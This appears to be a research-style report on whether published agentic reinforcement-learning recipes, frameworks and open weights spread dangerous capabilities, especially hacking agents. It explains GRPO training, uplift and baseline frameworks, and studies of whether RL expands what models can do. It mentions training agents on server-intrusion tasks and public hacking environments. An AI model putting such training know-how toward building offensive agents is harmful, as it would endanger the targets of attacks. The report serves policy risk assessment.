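# Do published recipes for training AI agents spread dangerous capabilities?

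## What is an agentic RL recipe, and what has been published?

Agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL) trains a language model to carry out tasks that take many steps. The model works as an agent, which means that it repeatedly takes an action with a tool, such as running a shell command or searching the web, and reads the result until the task ends. Training has the model attempt many such tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers use agentic RL after pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text from trillions of word fragments (tokens). All training after pretraining is called post-training, and the model from which a given round of further training starts is the base model for that round.

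A recipe is the published know-how for a training run: the code, data, tasks, scoring methods, settings and order of steps. Since 2025, several companies and research groups have published recipes for agentic RL, often along with the finished model. The method can be applied to any task whose outcome a program can score, including breaking into a test server. The security question is whether someone outside the leading laboratories could combine a published recipe with a downloadable model to cheaply produce an agent with dangerous skills.

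### One training step

In November 2025 Prime Intellect, a San Francisco start-up, released INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion parameters, and documented it in enough detail that a reader can follow a single task from start to finish. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes several environments, including one for repairing software. An environment is a resettable software setting in which an agent attempts a task, plus a checker that decides whether it succeeded. Here the setting is a container, a sealed-off miniature computer, holding a real project from the code-sharing site GitHub with a known problem. A harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and control flow, lets the agent run shell commands and edit files for up to 200 turns. Once the agent submits a fix, the checker runs the project's test suite to determine whether the right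 tests have gone from failing to passing. In the simplest scheme the reward is 1 if they have and 0 if not, so nobody has to show the model how to write the fix.

*LoongSage* (2026), the report on a training framework from the Chinese company Baidu, divides each training step into four stages. In the sampling stage, the current model makes a group of independent attempts at each task. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of the model's reasoning, its actions and the responses it received. The admission stage filters the trajectories, and the aggregation stage matches the remaining ones to the current version of the model. The update stage then changes the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in its better attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in its worse ones. The copy of the model that makes the attempts receives the new parameters,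 and the next step begins. Text from the tools does not count towards the update. In *GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, only tokens that the model wrote count.

How hard an attempt pulls on the parameters depends on its advantage, a measure of how much better it went than expected. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to supply the expectation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, makes do without one, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The other attempts in the group serve as the yardstick:

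advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, in the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the two successes together weigh as much as the six failures. (Dividing by seven instead of eight when averaging the squared distances gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. A pointless detour in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as strongly as the decisive command, and the difference between them shows up only over many attempts.

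If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and every difference from it. The standard deviation is also 0, so working code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantage is then zero for every token and the model does not change, although the eight attempts used as much computing time as any others. The same happens when all eight succeed. *RePO* (2025) names this as a limitation of GRPO on tasks that are much too hard or much too easy, and Senghaas and colleagues built a filter that discards both kinds of group.

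Larger groups help when a model rarely solves a task, but not when it never does. If a model solves a task once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one success. This probability is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. For a group of 32, the size Zhipu used for GLM-5's reasoning stage, it is about 28%.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that doing so inflates the advantage on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. A single success in a group of eight gets +2.65, while each success gets +1.00 when half the group succeeds. Senghaas and colleagues drop the division and subtract only the mean, as does *GLM-5* for its agent stage, which changes the advantages in the worked example to +0.75 and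 −0.25. Someone who copied the standard formula from a 2025 paper would therefore have a slightly different algorithm from the one used to train either model.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer collects finished trajectories and adjusts the model to reproduce them token by token. When the trajectories come from a stronger model, this is a form of distillation. SFT needs no environment during training and no successes from the learner, so it can improve a model that fails every attempt, when GRPO has nothing to learn from. But it needs a person or model that can already do the task, whereas RL needs only a checker. Most recipes use SFT first, then RL. Zhipu kept the agent's mistakes in the SFT trajectories for GLM-5 but excluded them from the training calculation, so that the model would learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

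### What anyone can download

The frameworks that run this loop are free. Among the best known are verl; SkyRL, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley; slime; and prime-rl, from Prime Intellect. *DAPO* (2025) described an open-source system for large-scale RL in March of that year. Zhipu wrote and published slime and, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025) and the later GLM-5 report, trained both of those models with it, so an outsider can download the tool that produced a leading open model.

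Much of the engineering in these frameworks aims to keep processors from sitting idle. One attempt at a software task may take two minutes and another an hour, so a framework that waits for every attempt to finish before updating the model leaves expensive processors unused. Asynchronous training avoids this by having some processors keep generating attempts while others update the model, but some trajectories then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which introduced prime-rl in May 2025, presented asynchronous training as the difference from frameworks such as verl, which then alternated between attempts and updates. By October 2026, the comparison in *LoongSage* listed an asynchronous mode for all five frameworks it covered, including verl. LoongSage has a core of about 16,000 lines of code and can train a model inside commercial harnesses such as Codex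 and Claude Code without changing them. Baidu released it with "validated training recipes", which are settings from its own runs that users can start from.

Environments used to be scarcer. In *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments*, The Decoder reported the company's view that large laboratories were spending millions on proprietary environments, which shut out open projects. Prime Intellect responded with the Environments Hub, a public registry where each environment is a small installable program containing a set of tasks, the loop that runs an attempt, and the functions that compute the reward. The registry held more than 500 environments by late 2025. Separate public collections turn GitHub issues into thousands of training tasks, and there are also collections for hacking.

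Ready-made trajectories are public too. One set, OpenResearcher, contains over 97,000 records of an agent doing web research, all generated with an open model from OpenAI. NVIDIA used it for the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), probably the fullest release by a large company so far. The release includes the weights from before and after post-training, much of the data, the training recipes and RL environments.

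Weights are the most commonly published component and the easiest to use. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, but they can learn little about the recipe from the weights alone. Even a model labeled "fully open" can be released without its full recipe. IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, the page for a 2026 model from an institute at the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, uses that label but offers only the final weights, with the data and training code still to come.

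### INTELLECT-3 in detail

INTELLECT-3 shows how far a good release goes. Senghaas and colleagues disclose:

- the base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which Zhipu had made and published;
- nine sources of SFT data with their sizes, about 220 billion tokens in all, much of it reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote;
- the environments in six fields (mathematics, code, science, logic, web research and software repair), all of them on the Hub;
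- the exact training objective, with the thresholds at which it ignores a token;
- the size of a step, 256 tasks with 16 attempts each, at about 1,500 seconds a step on 480 H200 processors;
- the overall effort, two months on a cluster of 512 such processors, including side experiments.

They also report methods that worked poorly. One way of fitting longer trajectories into memory reduced accuracy, and in an early comparison of algorithms, one algorithm's rewards collapsed partway through training.

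The report leaves out details about judgement calls. It gives no proportions for the six fields used in RL training, describing the mix only as "carefully tuned". Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-3*, mentions six months of ablations (experiments that change one ingredient to see what it does), but the report includes very few of them. A newcomer can therefore copy the final configuration but would have to guess which parts matter. This becomes a handicap as soon as the base model or the task changes.

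INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air, Zhipu's post-trained version of the same base model, on all six benchmarks in the report. It scored 90.8% against 84.6% on the 2024 questions of a mathematics competition and 69.3% against 61.5% on a coding test, but only 74.4% against 73.3% on graduate-level science questions. On these measures, a start-up post-trained Zhipu's base model better than Zhipu did. However, all six benchmarks test reasoning and knowledge rather than agent tasks, and Prime Intellect left heavier training on agentic environments for later. The best-documented recipe of 2025 is therefore weaker evidence that outsiders can train strong agents than it first appears.

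Developers of larger models withhold more. *GLM-5* explains how Zhipu converted real software issues into more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, but the only releases it announces are code and models. Zhipu took some of its training problems from internal pools and others from paid annotation firms. To find mathematics and science problems of the right difficulty, it kept those that its previous model usually failed but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. Even NVIDIA's much more open release depends partly on search tasks from data vendors, an internal environment for testing processor code, and trajectories from several Chinese models.

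### Do recipes matter?

One view is that recipes remove the last hard step. Outsiders could already download strong model weights and rent processors, but they didn't know how to keep a training run from failing. Zhipu found that a fast but slightly unpredictable sorting routine wrecked GLM-5's RL training within a few steps, and that a slower standard one fixed the problem. Senghaas and colleagues found that the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, a mismatch that can crash a run several days in. Each discovery took time on a large cluster, but a reader of the report can apply the fix with one line of configuration.

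Advocates can cite impressive results. *Orchard* (2026), from Microsoft Research and two universities, applied an open recipe to a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and reached 69.7% on software-engineering tasks, close to the scores of systems more than ten times its size. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* attributes a rise from 34.0% to 57.7% on an office-automation test to about 11 hours of GRPO on 128 processors. A company announcement on the site of Intel Capital, an investor in Prime Intellect, says that pretraining concentrated frontier AI in a few laboratories and that "RL breaks that open". Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the infrastructure for such training, but the *Orchard* figures are independent of the company.

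The opposing view is that a recipe is worth little without a strong base model and a great deal of computing power. The best argument for this view is that, under the GRPO formula, a model gets no signal from a task it never solves, however good the code is. Which tasks a model can sometimes solve depends heavily on its pretraining, and no recipe removes the need for the computing power that takes. GLM-5, for example, had 744 billion parameters and had been trained on 28.5 trillion tokens before post-training began. The developers of strong open-weight models have also usually done the agentic training themselves, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit without doing any training.

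NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose training recipe is published, scores 53.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working at a command line. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with a twentieth of the parameters, scores 79.8%, according to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*. Someone who wanted a capable agent would do better to download the Qwen model than to repeat NVIDIA's training. However, these scores don't show how much of the Qwen model's performance comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. If post-training made the difference, a recipe for it would be very useful.

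## How would one know that publishing a recipe spreads a capability?

A recipe spreads a dangerous capability only if someone can do something with it that they could not have done otherwise. The recipe's uplift is the difference between what an actor can do with it and what the same actor could do without it. Without the recipe, the actor would still have downloadable models, rented processors, paid access to stronger models, ordinary hacking tools and everyone else's publications.

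Nobody can observe what would have happened if a recipe had not been published, so researchers have built frameworks for reasoning about it. Four of these are relevant to agentic RL, although researchers designed them for other topics: research papers, pretraining, falling computing costs and released weights.

### Four frameworks

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then published a replica to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe took up that dispute in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), asking when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They consider whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession") and whether they can understand and use it ("absorption and application capacity"). Publication therefore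 makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker groups, and weights help anyone who cannot afford the training.

Shevlane and Dafoe rule out a common defence of publishing, that another group would soon have published the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to publish, but it doesn't measure the effect of a particular recipe. If five groups release equivalent recipes, the releases could together have a large effect even though withholding any one of them would have made no difference.

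Their conclusion about AI also fits hacking agents poorly. They argue that disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the vendor can write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically, but that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to patch. A hacking agent is AI misuse that exploits software flaws, so this contrast doesn't settle whether openness favours its victims.

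For evidence on how fast a capability has actually spread, the most detailed source is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for that research organisation in 2022. Cottier examined GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and eight similar models. The first successful attempt to replicate it, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. Computing power was the main obstacle and expertise the next. Cottier also separated the cost of the final training run from the total, which includes experiments and failures:

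| Model | Final run | Total computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $12 million | $49 million |
| OPT-175B (2022) | $1.7 million | $6 million |

These are rough estimates, and the 90% range for GPT-3's total runs from $15 million to $130 million, but in both cases nearly three quarters of the money went on something other than the final run. Meta spent that money even though OpenAI had already published GPT-3's architecture and settings, which might have been expected to save it. Cottier estimates that full disclosure of a model's settings saves a replicator only about 8% of the total computing cost. Open training code mattered more to weaker groups. Its absence delayed the volunteer collective EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and processors but did not know that such a model would be so useful. For developers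 that strong, announcing a result may spread a capability more than publishing the recipe does.

Agentic RL differs from Cottier's cases because its users can start from downloaded weights and skip pretraining, the part that held GPT-3's imitators back. The RL itself can take much less computing power. DeepSeek used about 100,000 processor-hours on RL for its reasoning model R1-Zero, 3.75% of the computing power that had gone into pretraining.

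The third framework concerns falling costs. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h, and a better recipe improves f_a. Either improvement has two consequences. A given performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). If everyone benefits equally, the biggest spenders reach each new capability first and the others follow later. The leaders lose their advantage only near a ceiling, where extra performance is either impossible or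 no longer useful.

The basic version of this model assumes that actors can use only models they have trained themselves and that all of them share in efficiency gains. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions later in the paper, and neither holds for published recipes. Released weights give small actors capabilities they could not have afforded to develop. Leading laboratories also increasingly keep their methods secret, so they may already know a recipe that is new to everyone else. In that case, publication produces an access effect for the followers but no performance effect for the leaders, and the gap narrows. By contrast, an article on Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that American companies can apply the savings from DeepSeek's efficient models to far larger clusters and pull further ahead. Either outcome is possible, depending on how much of a given recipe the leaders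 already knew.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) offers the most practical procedure. It estimates marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and older technology already pose. An analyst identifies the threat and the actors behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

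Kapoor and colleagues also worked through automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. Defenders could use the same tools. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model, and they judged the marginal risk low, assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They made that judgement in February 2024, before the agentic recipes of 2025 and 2026. Their procedure also assesses a finished model, which an evaluator can test, but the capability a recipe produces depends on the base model, and a better base model may appear a month after the recipe does.

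### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose that training an agent to a certain level of hacking skill costs $400,000, of which $150,000 is trial and error. A published recipe removes the trial and error, which lowers the cost to $250,000. Three actors with budgets of $100,000, $300,000 and $1 million want such an agent.

The recipe makes the training newly affordable only for the actor with $300,000. The actor with $100,000 still can't afford it, and the actor with $1 million already could, so the recipe just saves that actor money. In general, the recipe determines whether an actor can afford the training if their budget is at least $250,000 but less than $400,000.

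Now suppose a better free base model cuts the cost to $120,000 without the recipe and $75,000 with it. The zone moves down to between those two figures. The actor with $300,000 no longer needs the recipe, but the actor with $100,000 can now reach the level only by using it. Finally, suppose a free base model already meets the level without further training. Leaving aside the cost of running it, all three actors then have the capability, and the recipe contributes nothing.

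| Situation | Cost of reaching the level | Actor with $100,000 | Actor with $300,000 | Actor with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | $400,000 | no | no | yes |
| Original base model and recipe | $250,000 | no | yes | yes |
| Better base model | $120,000 | no | yes | yes |
| Better base model and recipe | $75,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Base model already at the level | $0 | yes | yes | yes |

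So as base models improve, a recipe's importance can rise before it falls. Better models can first bring the recipe within reach of poorer actors, who are presumably more numerous, and then make it irrelevant, at least for that level of skill. The same sequence starts again for a higher level. If the recipe came out in January and the last of these models in June, the recipe gave some actors a head start of up to five months, but it gave them none if all the models were already out.

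The example treats a recipe as a discount, which is too simple. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours to compare ways of running RL, mostly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. They fitted the results to a curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems that the model solves after C processor-hours of training, and R₀ is its share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows, C_mid is the value of C at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Many of the choices that practitioners debate, including how to normalise the advantage, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. For example, computing the model's last layer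 at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The higher precision reduces the mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that updates the model, a problem that Prime Intellect also ran into.

If the dangerous level in the example were a score of 0.55, an actor who did not know about the precision fix could not reach it on any budget, so the recipe would matter even to the actor with $1 million. It is an open question whether ceilings behave the same way for agents that take hundreds of actions.

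Khatri and colleagues also give a sense of how much computing a search for a good method can take. Their largest single run took 100,000 processor-hours, so a reader who copies the method can skip most of the computing that went into the study. But the study compared methods systematically, and a group that wanted one working agent would have searched less.

### Choosing the baseline

The last row of the table shows why any estimate of uplift depends on what counts as already available. OpenAI had to choose what to compare against before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company gave more weight than before to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology, and compared its model with closed models and with open ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

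A baseline of this kind rises with every release. Suppose eight successive releases each cut the $400,000 in the example by $50,000. Each looks like a small change from the one before, but together they make the capability free. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this a "boiling frog" effect. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that increments can compound even if each one seems acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers also don't share a baseline.

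One remedy is to use two baselines. Comparing a recipe with today's alternatives gives an estimate of what withholding it would achieve. The second baseline, an option that Williams and colleagues list, is the alternatives that existed on a fixed past date. Comparing today's alternatives with the older ones gives an estimate of how much difference all the releases since then have made. A recipe can have almost no effect by the first measure and still belong to a body of publications that has a large effect by the second.

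### Four tests for the evidence

One test is whether the recipe improves a given base model. A fair experiment changes only the training and keeps the starting weights, the harness and the number of attempts the same. Prime Intellect's comparison of INTELLECT-3 with GLM-4.5-Air came fairly close, since both models were trained from the same base.

An improvement on a benchmark then has to carry over to real targets. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that benchmark gains lead to harm only through long causal chains that involve people, particular targets and circumstances. An attack has several stages, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes looking for the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most resources from attackers. Suppose an attack has three independent stages that succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and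 0.1, so that the whole attack works 8.1% of the time. Perfecting one of the easy stages raises this to 9%, while improving the hard stage from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it to 16.2%. A recipe that helps only with easy stages may therefore produce a high benchmark score but very few additional break-ins.

It also matters whether hostile actors use the recipe. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), itself a study of how to train agents more efficiently, warns that a malicious actor could use similar methods to generate many realistic practice settings. The warning describes a possibility, not an actual case. Actual cases would be hard to detect. A company that serves a closed model can inspect its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own machines, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that hostile actors are not using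 the recipe.

Few studies establish whether attackers would have gained a capability anyway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the counterfactual risk of open-weight models as unresolved. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds an explicit baseline for each scenario, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, but it compares attackers who get no significant help from AI with attackers who use it fully. To isolate the effect of a recipe, a study must use a baseline in which the attacker already has AI: the best downloadable model, unmodified and in a good harness, plus whatever a closed model will do for a paying customer.

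## Can reinforcement learning teach an agent what its base model cannot do?

Anyone who downloads a base model can let it attempt a task many times and keep the attempt that works. If reinforcement learning (RL) only makes the model succeed more often at tasks it already solves occasionally, an actor who can pay for extra attempts could get much of the benefit without any training. A training recipe gives that actor a new capability if RL lets the model solve tasks the base model never solves. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether RL can do this. In mathematics, most of the evidence suggests that RL mainly improves reliability. Agents seem to gain more than reliability, although one of the main experiments provides weaker evidence than its headline result suggests.

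### Many attempts at one task

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, researchers have a model make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed.

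Suppose a base model succeeds in 2 of 64 attempts. Its pass@1, or first-try accuracy, is 2/64, about 3%. The chance that 32 attempts drawn from those 64 all fail is (32 × 31)/(64 × 63) ≈ 0.25, so its pass@32, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 75%. Now suppose training raises first-try accuracy to 50%, or 32 successes in 64. The base model could already do the task, although the gain would look like a new skill on a leaderboard. Anyone able to run 64 attempts and check the results already had a solution.

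Researchers define a model's capability boundary as the set of tasks it can solve at least once, given unlimited attempts. Experiments allow only a limited number of attempts, so the measured boundary is noisy. If two models each solve a task 1% of the time, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them will succeed at least once in 64 attempts. It will then look as if only one model can solve the task.

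### The case that RL only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with the models they started from on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The starting models included Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In mathematics, the models had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem, depending on the test.

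The RL models scored higher on the first try, in one case by nearly 30 points. With more attempts per problem, the base models caught up and then overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher with 128 attempts. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

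Longer training widened the base model's lead at pass@256. On held-out mathematics problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% for the base model to 25.1% after 150 steps of GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts within a group, and to 28.3% after 450 steps. Pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues' explanation is that the base model's output probabilities determine which solutions turn up during training, and the update then shifts probability towards the common ones, so rare ones become rarer.

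Distillation had a different effect. A Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its stronger model R1 stayed well above its base model along the whole curve. The limit that Yue and colleagues describe therefore applies to RL, and other kinds of post-training can exceed it.

One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is also correct. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter RL model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. But lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for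 24 of them. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

However, their results are less uniform than their summary. On one standard mathematics test, all six RL algorithms they compared finished slightly above the base model at k = 256, scoring between 96.4% and 97.4% against its 96.2%. It is safer to conclude that RL adds little to the boundary than that it always shrinks it. Still, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a net loss when it counted individual questions across several models. After RL, more questions lost all their verified solutions than gained their first.

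### Does more training help?

These runs may have been too short. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested longer training on a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* Much of the early improvement came from the model learning to put its answers in the format that the grader required. The researchers could reproduce most of that gain by amplifying a few formatting-related patterns inside the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Over another 2,000 steps of training, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model's reasoning improved, but higher accuracy doesn't show whether it can solve problems that it couldn't solve before training.

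They also looked at 29 grade-school problems that a related model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each one within 64 attempts. But it already succeeded on about a quarter of single attempts at these problems, so the result is weak evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary RL with a three-round procedure on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. In each round of the other procedure, the researchers found problems that the model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and ran RL again. After the three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models.

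A model learns nothing from GRPO on a task it always fails, but a few demonstrations can help it succeed for the first time. The resulting gain comes from both the teacher's demonstrations and the RL, so it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. But someone who wants a better model may need only a few dozen worked examples to get past the base model's limits.

### Agents that search

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might do more for agents, because an agent receives new information as it works. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the film before it can look up the director. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets.

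In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows up to T rounds with a tool. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, one with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one worked trajectory per question. The reinforcement learning run took about 55 hours on a single processor. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 200 test questions, with up to five tool rounds per attempt. In 100 of these questions the second search depended on the first, and in the other 100 the two searches were independent. Each model also tried 100 mathematics problems without a tool.

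| Model | Dependent searches | Independent searches | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77 | 82 | 84 |
| SFT | 73 | 85 | 89 |
| RL | 81 | 86 | 84 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model solved five questions that the base model never solved in any attempt, and failed every attempt at one that the base model did solve. Its first-try accuracy was slightly lower (33.5% against 36.3%), and it did better than the base model only when both had about four or more attempts at each question. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded the range of questions the model could solve.

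A split of five to one is weak evidence for that. If RL had made no difference, each of the six questions the models disagreed on would have been equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this lopsided would happen about 22% of the time. Differences of this size can apparently arise by chance, since the mathematics column shows the SFT model solving five more problems than the base model despite having trained only on search questions. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains against two losses, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, but nobody planned the comparison in advance, and there was only one full RL run.

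The evidence that RL outperformed SFT is stronger. On the dependent searches, RL solved nine questions that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that RL missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But the result applies to a particular kind of SFT, using demonstrations that Zhai and colleagues built from a template. The SFT model became repetitive, producing about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the base model and 45 for the RL model. SFT on varied trajectories from a strong teacher might have worked much better.

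Zhai and colleagues also examined how the RL model had changed, and they describe the change as "reweighting". The RL model made more use of strategies the base model already had, mostly in how it reasoned about the search results, and it didn't learn to chain more searches together. So even the main finding in favour of expansion involves no new strategy.

### Broader evidence from agents

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it covers several tasks, two model sizes and three RL algorithms. The RL agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts, k, rose to 128, including on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The base models might still catch up with more attempts, as some did in mathematics beyond k = 128, but such a consistent lead is hard to dismiss as noise.

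The lead depended on how many turns the agent had. The table shows pass@8, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO.

| Task | Base, quarter of the turns | RL, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | RL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Programming with test feedback | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Tool calling | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
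| Database queries | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

When the agent had few turns, RL made it slightly worse, and considerably worse at programming. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put a smaller base model and its RL version in identical situations and scored their next actions. The RL model chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of navigation situations. RL had mainly taught it to recover from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a mistake, the RL model chose the better action in about two thirds of cases and went on to finish 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

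More ambitious agent training has produced larger gains, but these were mostly measured as ordinary success rates. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The trained model outscored the untrained 9-billion-parameter model in the same family, which reached 56.2%. *T1* (2026) reports that a command-line agent improved from 20.0% to 28.3% with SFT and then to 38.0% with RL on a hard version of Terminal-Bench. These results show that recipes can be very useful, but not whether the base models would have solved the same tasks in 100 attempts. The studies that did measure the limits of what models can solve used models with no more than 32 billion parameters.

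### Combining known skills

One plausible reason agents would gain more from RL than models that answer a mathematics question in one go is that agent tasks consist largely of familiar steps in unfamiliar combinations, and RL seems able to teach combinations. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model first learned simple functions such as f and g separately. RL then helped it learn to compute f(g(x)), which had been left out of the first stage. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that RL produced new combinations when the model already had the component skills, and otherwise only amplified existing abilities.

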